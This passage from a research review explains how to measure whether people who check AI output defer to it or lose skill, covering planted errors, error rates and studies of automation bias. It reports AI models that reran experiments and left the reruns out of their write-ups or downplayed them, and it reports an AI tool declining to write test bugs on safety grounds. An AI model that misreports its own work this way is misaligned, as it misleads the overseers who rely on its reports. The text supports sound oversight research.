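Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. The rate at which experts abandoned a correct estimate for an incorrect one after seeing inaccurate AI advice was about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make such switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts depended less on the AI.

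Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with the AI, because experts don't always give the same estimate twice. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much their estimates normally vary. Collecting both answers in one sitting would largely avoid the problem. But people are less likely to follow an AI when they have already formed their own judgement, so a test that always asks for a first answer may understate how much they defer to AI at work.

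*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses people's first answers to calculate how well they could do if they combined their own information with the AI's in the best possible way. The researcher can then compare this with how well people actually do when they see the AI's advice.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Researchers can also look for deference without collecting first answers, by scoring people separately on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were factual questions, while others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements, three for each item in each of three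 conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the human answer.

In one condition, the raters worked alone. In a second, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with short reasons. In the third, Google's model Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the raters.

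Shi and colleagues define two measures. The first, q₀, is the share of items that people answer correctly among those the model gets wrong. The second, q₁, is the same share among the items the model gets right. If m is the model's own accuracy, then people's overall accuracy is

(1 − m) × q₀ + m × q₁

The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it. The last column follows from the formula and the other figures.

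| | Overall accuracy | Model wrong (q₀) | Model right (q₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | about 76% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | about 84% |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | about 78% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% | about 89% |

People did much worse with Sonnet's suggestions on the items where the model needed correcting, although the first column alone shows little difference. Sonnet was wrong on roughly 1,370 items. Raters working alone answered about 500 of these correctly, and raters with its suggestions only about 280.

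Overall accuracy barely moved because the people and the models were already about equally accurate. Suppose people replaced four in ten of their own answers with Sonnet's, regardless of which was right. Sonnet's accuracy was 65.3 percent, so people's overall accuracy would rise by only about one point. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy would fall from 36.7 to 22 percent, close to what Shi and colleagues observed.

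In one item, for example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. Raters had to say whether the report was deceptive, and the reference answer was no. All three raters who worked alone got this right. Sonnet offered both answers, with a reason for each, and all three raters who saw its suggestions chose the wrong one. They were less confident on average than those who worked alone. More generally, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was correct, raters seldom chose the correct one. On the dataset about deceptive messages, they chose it in 11 percent of the responses that picked one of Sonnet's candidates.

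But the raters in that example who answered correctly alone were not the ones who answered incorrectly with help, because each rater took part in only one condition within each dataset. Shi and colleagues therefore can't say whether a particular person knew the answer and gave it up. They call the comparisons observational because they collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. The groups may have differed in skill or in how much they used the web, which the researchers did not track.

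"Model wrong" refers to the answer the model gave on its own, not to what the rater saw. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped a rater, so its advice could be wrong even when its own answer was right. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini gave the correct name on its own, but the raters saw only its smaller questions and partial answers, and they gave three different wrong names.

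The researchers did not follow anyone over time. They collected the judgements within about a month and had no earlier scores for these raters. The results are therefore evidence of an immediate effect of assistance, but not evidence for or against deskilling.

The study also shows how easily the procedure can create a difference between conditions. At first, the researchers mistakenly included older ratings in the unaided condition. On one dataset, this gave it about seven answers per question, against about three in the other conditions. A vote among more people is usually more accurate, so the extra answers made working alone look better than it was and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, the researchers' software discarded 25.8 percent of unaided answers because raters had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded almost none from the condition with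 Gemini, where the form restricted what people could type. The researchers corrected both problems. Conditions being compared should have the same answer form and the same number of judgements per question.

### The minimum set of conditions

To distinguish deference from lost competence, a researcher needs to test the same reviewers on comparable cases in at least two conditions, unaided and aided, at every test date. Suppose that in the first year, the payment reviewers catch 70 percent of planted errors unaided and 60 percent when the automated checker wrongly reports that the code is safe. Three years later, they catch only 35 percent when the checker is wrong. If they still catch 70 percent unaided, they have kept their skill but follow the checker more. If they now catch 45 percent unaided, most of the fall comes from something other than the checker, and lost competence is a likely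 explanation. The aided score alone can't distinguish these cases because it is 35 percent in both. A company that measured only the unaided score would detect the loss of competence but miss the growing deference.

The aided cases must include some where the checker is wrong, because otherwise a reviewer who always follows it gets a perfect score. They should also include some where it is right, to show whether reviewers use good advice. The researcher should score the two kinds of case separately, as Shi and colleagues did. Half of the reviewers can see a given case with the checker's report and half without it, and the groups can swap for the next case, so that differences between cases don't affect the comparison. With this design, no reviewer has to judge the same code twice or commit to an answer before seeing the report.

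These two conditions don't detect one kind of deference. Even without a checker, the reviewer sees the agent's finished code and may approve it because she trusts the agent. When the task is a diagnosis, the researcher can address this by asking for the reviewer's own answer before she sees the AI's. A code reviewer can't easily give her own answer without writing the program, but the researcher can ask her what a safe change would have to do before showing her the agent's change. If she writes that every retry must carry the same reference number and then approves the moved line, she still has the knowledge but did not apply it. If she mentioned reference numbers three years ago and no longer does, she may have lost the knowledge. The question also reminds her what to look for, so the researcher should ask it for only a few cases and score those separately.

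In the unaided condition, lower effort can still look like lost skill. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests this may have affected its own results. Recording how long reviewers spend helps tell the two apart, since a reviewer who now takes four minutes instead of twelve may be trying less hard.

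## Choosing which errors to plant

The moved line can show whether a reviewer knows how double charges happen, but measuring how well she checks the agent's work requires twenty or more errors of different kinds. A researcher can collect errors the AI system has made, have experts write new ones, or prompt a model to produce them.

### Natural, expert-written and model-generated errors

Mistakes from real AI output are the most realistic. The payment company could go through its repaired bugs and pick out those the agent introduced. But that collection would contain only mistakes that somebody eventually caught, and a test of detection also needs mistakes that nobody has noticed. To find those, experts would have to examine a random sample of the agent's output, which takes a lot of time when errors are rare. If 3 percent of the agent's changes contain a serious mistake, the experts would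 need to examine about 670 changes to collect 20. The company also can't choose which mistakes it finds. One change may contain two faults, and another may contain a fault that several reviewers remember fixing.

An expert who writes the errors has much more control. She can take a verified version of the payment program, move one line, and know that nothing else has changed. She can also balance the set, with as many omissions as wrong numbers. But she plants the errors she imagines the AI makes, and those may be the errors a junior colleague would make.

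A model can write dozens of flawed versions in minutes, in the same style as the rest of its output. Some won't contain real errors, and others will change more than the researcher asked for, so experts still have to check every one. Models may also refuse. When Zietsman (2026) designed one set of planted bugs to test AI code reviewers, six models helped, but another tool, Amazon Q, declined on safety grounds. And when asked for errors, a model can produce only those it can identify, which may differ from the ones it makes unprompted.

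The methods can be combined. If the agent once wrote code for the shop's booking program that didn't handle cancelled orders, an expert can recreate that mistake in the payment program, where no reviewer has seen it. The error is then based on a real AI mistake, and the expert still controls where it appears.

### Fault seeding and mutation testing

Planting errors is an old technique in software, originally meant to test people. In 1970, in *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg suggested adding random errors to a program and recording how many the programmer found. He took the idea from radar stations, where the system showed operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance.

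Harlan Mills used fault seeding, the planting of known bugs, to estimate how many real bugs a program still contained. Suppose a researcher plants 20 bugs, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 that nobody planted. If planted and real bugs are equally easy to find, the 30 are about three-quarters of the real bugs, so about 10 remain. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls the assumptions behind such estimates troubling and advises against placing much confidence in them. If a company tests its reviewers with planted errors and concludes that those who catch 75 percent of them also catch 75 percent of real errors, it too is assuming that both kinds are equally easy to find.

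In 1978, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward proposed what became known as mutation testing, which measures the quality of a program's automated tests. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on every mutant. If many mutants behave just like the original under the tests, the tests are weak. One of the sample changes in *Fault-Based Testing* is moving the end of a block of code by one statement, which is close to what the researcher did to the payment program.

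Small changes are a fair substitute for real bugs only under two assumptions. The first, called the competent programmer hypothesis, is that a faulty program differs only slightly from a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues justify this in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* by assuming that the programmer is competent and understands the task well. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

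Neither assumption is safe for people reviewing AI output. A coding agent can misunderstand a task and write fluent code that is far from correct. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies, including a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models. Those respondents found misunderstandings harder to fix than other bugs because the code departed so much from what they had asked for. The coupling effect is a claim about automated tests, and people can catch simple errors but miss harder ones. Those who checked greenhouse gas figures for Beck and colleagues caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the violations of reporting rules.

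According to *Fault-Based Testing*, a mutant should at least compile, and it should misbehave in only a small share of test cases, since a program that fails almost every test is a poor model of the faults that escape notice. A planted error should likewise survive the checks that the AI's work normally passes before a person sees it. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour. In one of the chapter's examples, the original program stops when a counter is greater than or equal to a limit, and the mutant stops only when the two are equal. The programs behave identically because the counter rises one step at a time and can't skip past the limit. A study that didn't check for equivalence would wrongly record a miss when a reviewer accepted that change.

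### A classification of errors

The table sorts errors into seven classes, with examples from the agent's payment program and the note it wrote to accompany the change.

| Class | Example | What the reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The note gives 30 days as the time the bank remembers a reference number, but the true figure is one day | The bank's manual |
| Invented source | The note cites section 12 of the manual, which has only nine sections | The bank's manual |
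| Faulty reasoning | The note concludes that retries are safe because nobody complained last month, although it also mentions that retries were switched off then | Only the note |
| Omission | The program does nothing if the customer cancels during the two-second wait | Knowledge of how payments go wrong |
| Wrong number | The note lists 12 failures in 200 test charges and gives the failure rate as 12 percent | Only the note |
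| Breach of a convention | The program converts every price to hundredths, including prices in yen, which has no smaller unit | Knowledge of currencies |
| Overstated result | The note reports that failures fell by half but leaves out that the agent ran the trial six times and chose the best run | The log of the trials |

The moved line breaks a convention, since creating a new reference number for each attempt is wrong only because of how banks treat those numbers.

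The last column, which lists the evidence needed to catch the error, matters as much as the class. Any careful reader can spot some errors from the page alone, but others require domain knowledge or an outside check, such as looking up a source or reading a log. Errors of the same class can require different evidence. A reader can see on the page that a failure rate contradicts the figures beside it, but if the agent miscopied the number of failures from the log, the reviewer can catch the error only by checking the log. The researcher should therefore record both the class and the evidence needed, and then confirm that the reviewer has that evidence.

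Invented sources are hard to catch by reading alone because they can look exactly like real ones. Harvard Medical School's *How Evidence-Based Medicine Can Provide Solutions for AI's Most Common Errors* describes a course in which students list each claim an AI makes, its source, the type of source, and whether the source supports the claim. The last item suggests a subtler error to plant, a real source that doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

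Overstated results can be even harder to catch, because every sentence may be true. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way to train AI models. Both models reran almost identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A researcher could plant the same error by deleting the sentence that discloses the reruns from an honest write-up. Reviewers would need the experiment logs to find it.

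### Boundary bugs and convention bugs

Zietsman's three small experiments show that error detection can depend heavily on whether the evidence is in the material being reviewed. The reviewers were AI models, so the results are not estimates of what people would catch.

In the first experiment, Claude reviewed five short Python functions five times each and found the bug every time. These were textbook boundary bugs, such as a list that ends one item too early or a calendar that mishandles leap years at the turn of a century. The bugs in the second experiment broke the conventions of a profession. Claude found three of them in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. The last was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points with a straight line, where bond markets use a logarithmic method. Claude missed it in all five runs, each time raising a concern about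 the order of the data instead and declaring the function correct.

For the third experiment, Zietsman used four AI tools built on models from three families. Each tool reviewed each function five times.

| Convention the function broke | Runs that found the bug |
|---|---|
| A rule for calculating electricity bills | 20 of 20 |
| The hour at which the gas industry's day begins | 17 of 20 |
| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 15 of 20 |
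| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 5 of 20 |
| Which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis | 0 of 20 |

The fuel bug swapped the two reserves, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. The swap seems plausible because people might expect larger aircraft to need a larger reserve. Claude missed the bug in every run and confidently stated the swapped figures as the official rule, while Google's Gemini caught it every time.

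With only five functions per experiment, these results are only suggestive. Every function contained a bug, so the experiments didn't measure how often the models would have objected to sound code. People may also find the same errors easy or hard for different reasons than the models do. A bond trader would probably notice the wrong interest-rate method at once, and a tired programmer could easily miss an off-by-one error that Claude caught five times out of five. How hard an error is to catch therefore depends on the reviewer, so a researcher who plants a convention error first has to decide which reviewers ought to know the convention.

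The experiments suggest that human checking may add most where AI reviewers miss errors. If the company already runs an AI reviewer over every change, textbook boundary bugs will seldom reach a person. Zietsman argues that the most serious cases involve rules found only in a company's internal documents, which no model has seen in training. A company testing its own staff can include these cases more easily than a public experiment can. For example, the payment company might plant a refund that breaks its policy on expired cards.

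### What Qazi and colleagues measured

One randomised trial in medicine is a good example of planted errors, and of how the choice of score limits what such a trial can show. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), later published in NEJM AI, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using and evaluating AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

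Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3 percent, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the physician's first-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5 and 76.1 percent. So wrong advice made trained physicians less accurate, even though they were free to ignore it. If these averages cover all six vignettes and the errors lowered accuracy only on the three flawed ones, the adjusted gap in overall diagnostic accuracy on those three would be about 28 points.

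The 73.3 percent score combines several things, so it doesn't measure how many errors the physicians caught. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a registration of the trial, describes the planned marking scheme. A physician names three possible diagnoses and gets a point for each plausible one. She also gets points for the findings that support or oppose each diagnosis, up to two points for her first choice of diagnosis, and up to two points for each of three next steps.

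Suppose the flawed advice is that a patient with a blood clot in the lung is having a heart attack. One physician accepts this and ranks the heart attack first, but she lists the clot second, describes the findings well and orders the scan that would reveal the clot, so she loses only a point or two. Another sees that the advice is wrong and ranks the clot first, but she runs short of time and leaves half the findings blank, so she scores lower than the first physician despite catching the error.

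Some physicians may never have seen the planted errors, since about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. A physician who ignored ChatGPT and reached the right diagnosis didn't detect an error, and one who misdiagnosed a case with flawed advice might have done so without the advice. The comparison between groups accounts for this on average, so the trial is good evidence that flawed advice does harm, but it doesn't measure how many errors physicians noticed. To measure that, the researchers would have had to record which recommendations each physician opened and ask her whether each one was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it.

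The trial's public register entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also calls for errors that are subtle, clinically significant and identifiable by trained doctors. These requirements are sensible, but a researcher who writes an error can't easily judge whether it meets them, because she already knows where it is.

### Validating the errors and the clean cases

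To validate a case, at least two experts who had no part in writing the errors first examine the unaltered output, with plenty of time and every relevant document. Once they agree that it is correct, the researcher plants the error and gives the flawed version to other experts, who list everything wrong with it without knowing what she changed. If they find a second fault, she repairs it or drops the case, because the study could not properly score a reviewer who correctly flagged only that fault. The researcher then reveals the planted error and asks the experts whether it is wrong on every reasonable reading and what harm it would do. If they disagree, the case is unsuitable.

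Clean cases need the same scrutiny, since output that nobody has complained about may still be faulty. *Fault-Based Testing* reports that one of its authors regularly used the chapter's running example program and believed it to be correct, until work on the chapter exposed a real fault in it.

Unnoticed faults in clean cases lower the best reviewers' scores. The payment reviewer in the earlier example flagged 2 of 20 clean changes. If both contained real faults, she raised no false alarms and found two errors the experts had missed. A less skilled colleague who accepted all 20 would still score better. When several reviewers raise the same objection to a clean case, the experts should look at it again.

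A pilot with people similar to the eventual reviewers then shows how hard the errors are. An error that everyone finds, or that no one finds, can't distinguish good reviewers from poor ones, so the researcher normally removes it. But small pilots give only a rough estimate. In a pilot of ten people, there is about a one-in-three chance that all ten will find an error that 90 percent of reviewers would find. A study of skill loss also needs errors that most reviewers catch at the start, because a hit rate of 10 percent has little room to fall. The errors that no one finds deserve a separate report. If the experts have confirmed that such an error is real, serious and findable with the evidence provided, the company has learned of a danger that its reviewers currently miss.

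Finally, nothing but the error itself should give it away. An edited sentence may be blunter than the ones around it, or a comment may still describe the code as it was before the change. Zietsman ran into several such problems. In the second experiment, the function descriptions originally stated the conventions the code broke, so Claude only had to compare the two. In the third, the gas-industry function loaded a date tool it never used. Amazon Q found the bug in all five runs with that line present, but in only two after Zietsman removed it. Gemini had read the experiment's specification files from disk, so Zietsman had to rerun it without access to them. Human reviewers could find similar clues in a file's editing history.

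One precaution is to edit the clean cases too, by rewording a sentence or moving a harmless line, so that signs of editing no longer indicate an error. The researcher can also show people from outside the field 40 pairs of flawed and clean versions and ask them which version in each pair was tampered with. Someone guessing would get 27 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so a score that high suggests the style is revealing the errors. This test works only for errors that take specialist knowledge or an outside check to find, because anyone can notice a column of figures that doesn't add up.

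### Keeping the errors representative of current models

A set of errors written in 2023 might be mostly crude fabrications and bad arithmetic, which current models seldom produce. Reviewers could do well on it and still miss the errors that current models do make. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 72 physicians with errors planted in the output of a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1.

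The kinds of planted error have to change along with the model that writes the text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a study of visual tasks, classified 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributed 53 percent to misperceiving something visible in the image, such as size or direction, and 41 percent to wrong inferences about what the image didn't show, such as a hidden quantity or an earlier event. Faulty logic accounted for only 5 percent. If a company's AI system reads charts, scans or photographs of damaged goods, the planted errors should therefore include many misread details followed by sound reasoning from them.

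These percentages don't describe AI errors in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* contains only visual tasks. Gao and colleagues' review is more relevant to a coding agent that works entirely with text. The studies they reviewed most often reported functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. Practitioners in a survey they describe considered most bugs easy to identify, but had difficulty with misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases. For the payment company, an unhandled cancellation would therefore be a better error to plant than a missing bracket.

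The overstated write-ups that Owen and Bye describe are a good model for errors to plant in AI-written research reports. The next release, GPT-6 Astra, still had this problem. It scored higher on the same task by partly recreating a published method that it had evidently learned in training, and its write-up didn't mention that method.

Researchers can also collect realistic errors by running the same task many times, because models are inconsistent. The five best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. The correct runs, once experts have verified them, can serve as clean cases. They come from the same model and share its style, which removes most of the clues that editing leaves behind. However, experts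 need time to sort a few wrong answers from many correct ones.

The best guide to which errors to plant is the output of the company's own AI system. Before each round of testing, experts can examine a fresh random sample of that output, record the class of each error and the evidence needed to find it, and adjust the planted set to match. Rare errors that could do great harm should make up a larger share of the planted set than of the system's actual errors. Some old cases must stay unchanged so that scores from different years can be compared.

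### What a score on planted errors covers

The score measures detection only of the kinds of errors the researcher planted, however carefully she chose them. Gan and Gan similarly tie the capability to be measured to a specified error and a specified detection task. A reviewer who finds every wrong number may still accept an invented source, and adding more wrong numbers to the test would not reveal this.

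For this reason, a single overall hit rate can mislead. If four-fifths of the planted errors were simple slips and one-fifth were violations of reporting rules, the people in the experiment by Beck and colleagues would have a hit rate of about 72 percent. With the proportions reversed, their hit rate would be 41 percent. Both figures depend as much on the researcher's choice of errors as on the reviewers. Reporting a separate hit rate for each class avoids this problem, provided that each class contains enough errors.

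Even a full set of hit rates covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the payment agent begins to fail in a way that no expert has seen before, the company will have no planted example of that failure, so it will have no score for how well its reviewers would notice it.

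## Setting how often errors appear and what reviewers are told

Once the payment company has a set of validated errors, it has to decide how many clean cases to mix them with. It could give a reviewer 20 flawed changes among 80 clean ones, or hide the same 20 among 980. The number of cases she must read is the number of planted errors divided by the share of cases that contain one:

- at a rate of 20 percent, 20 / 0.20 = 100 cases
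- at a rate of 2 percent, 20 / 0.02 = 1,000 cases

At fifteen minutes a case, the first test takes 25 hours and the second takes 250, or more than six working weeks. Breast screening is even harder to imitate. Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a realistic test with 20 cancers would need at least 5,000 cases. Laboratory experiments usually avoid the problem by putting a target in half the images.

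This shortcut is a problem because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. What they catch also depends on what they have recently found and expect to find.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, the task of finding a particular object in a cluttered picture. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage images. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

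Experts at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but 12 percent of the same cancers in the session, according to the news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. A reading session differs from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a company tested its reviewers at a high error rate in the first year and a low one in the third, detection could fall by this much even if they had lost no skill.

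The rate of each kind of error matters as well as the overall rate. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A payment reviewer who sees a wrong number every week and an invented source once a year may therefore miss the invented source even if she is usually alert. To compare scores across years, the researcher has to keep the share of each kind of error constant.

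Part of the explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something they don't expect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift of this kind, with no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Professionals were not significantly less prone to the shift than novices. It was larger when the two target rates being compared were further apart, so lowering the error rate from 20 percent to 10 would probably matter less than lowering it from 50 percent to 2. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

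People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare, and so examine fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some of the resulting misses are hasty responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people make far fewer of these misses if they can correct their last response. A test should therefore let a reviewer reopen a change she just approved if she could do so at work.

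These experiments used pictures, and many of the tasks took only seconds. Checking a payment change takes minutes of reading and reasoning, so the effect could be larger or smaller there. But a code reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking and how much doubt justifies an objection, and her expectations probably affect at least one of those decisions.

### The first error from a reliable system

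Reviewing a change after approving forty correct ones in a row differs from reviewing one ten minutes after finding a fault. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman addressed the first situation in their 1996 paper, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. A test with one failure is realistic for a reliable system, but it yields only one hit or miss per person. The researcher can't repeat it with the same people because they now know that the system can fail.

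A more practical design starts with a run of correct output and then introduces several errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this design. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

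| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have hidden the advantage of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right. That group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

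The ten correct suggestions at the start are a trust-building phase. They give every participant the same good experience of the system, condensing what might take months with a real product. Without this phase, one radiologist might see a wrong suggestion on her first case and distrust everything after it, while another might see nine correct ones first. Their scores would then reflect the random order of the suggestions as well as their skill.

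But ten cases are a short track record, and the radiologists then saw wrong suggestions 30 percent of the time, which *Augmentation or erosion?* points out is far more often than with systems in clinical use. Anyone who noticed the first few errors had reason to become suspicious, so the average over all 12 errors may understate how often radiologists would follow the first wrong suggestion from a system they trusted. A researcher can check this by reporting results for the first error separately and varying which error comes first.

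Dratsch and colleagues also had no group that skipped the trust-building phase, so the experiment can't show how much difference that phase made. They also didn't compare the results with reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging's *new study ai bias and mammography assessment* reports, so some of the 12 cases may have been ones that radiologists would have misjudged anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a smaller study that did include this comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without an AI system that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. That test set also contained an unusually high share of AI errors.

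### When the AI is wrong half the time

Some experiments use far higher error rates. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used a chatbot that gave wrong answers about half the time. Across three experiments, 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Most could consult the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

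The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 percent of the time.

Many of them would have given that answer anyway, because it was the mistake people tend to make unaided. The drop below 45.8 percent is therefore better evidence that the chatbot misled people.

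Nobody told the participants which of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so they had no easy way to discover how unreliable it was. People with access to it were about 12 points more confident in their answers than people without it. Reviewers who don't notice errors won't necessarily become suspicious, even when the error rate is high.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they weren't just more suspicious of everything. Because they received pay and feedback together, we can't tell which one helped. Rejections of wrong answers doubled even though the two groups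 presumably had the same ability, so a company that paid its reviewers for accuracy in the first year but not in the third could mistake a drop in motivation for deskilling.

These results can't be carried over directly to a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time. Suppose people's accuracy stayed at 71.0 percent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, whatever the error rate. With a chatbot that was wrong 2 percent of the time, people would solve about 70 percent of the puzzles, compared with 45.8 percent alone. Using the chatbot would lower their overall score only if it were wrong more than about 64 percent of the time. The experiment shows that people often accept a fluent wrong answer without working the problem out, but it doesn't show that relying on a highly accurate system is a mistake.

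They would probably accept wrong answers at least as readily from a system that rarely errs, because they would have more reason to trust it and less practice at finding its mistakes. The work on rare targets also suggests this. However, someone who approves code for a living has more at stake than someone solving puzzles online, and may know how the system tends to behave. A researcher could measure the effect by randomly assigning reviewers to sets with errors in 50, 20 or 2 percent of cases and including the same planted errors in each set. None of the experiments on AI described here varied the error rate in this way and measured how many errors people caught.

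### How a discovered error affects later reviews

Planted errors affect how people treat the system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

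Errors therefore made people only slightly less willing to use the AI. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain some of the difference between these values and their bids. Errors on simple diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, so planting only difficult errors may not prevent this reaction. The researchers pointed out every error and then summarised them, so the experiment shows how people react to errors they know about, but not whether they become better at finding others.

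The study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some evidence on that question, because it included both hidden errors and tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed its tests. When a hidden error came in the task right after a visible failure, participants found and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task that the agent completed correctly came in between, they did so in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each task was. Across all tasks, participants dealt with close to 40 percent of hidden errors whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. A failure may restore attention, but only briefly. One interviewee recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it."

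Participants in that study improved more after learning their results. They fixed 28 percent of hidden errors in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers told them how their first solutions had fared. Some of this gain could come from practice with the interface. Either way, a researcher who reveals results halfway through a test can't treat the two halves as equivalent.

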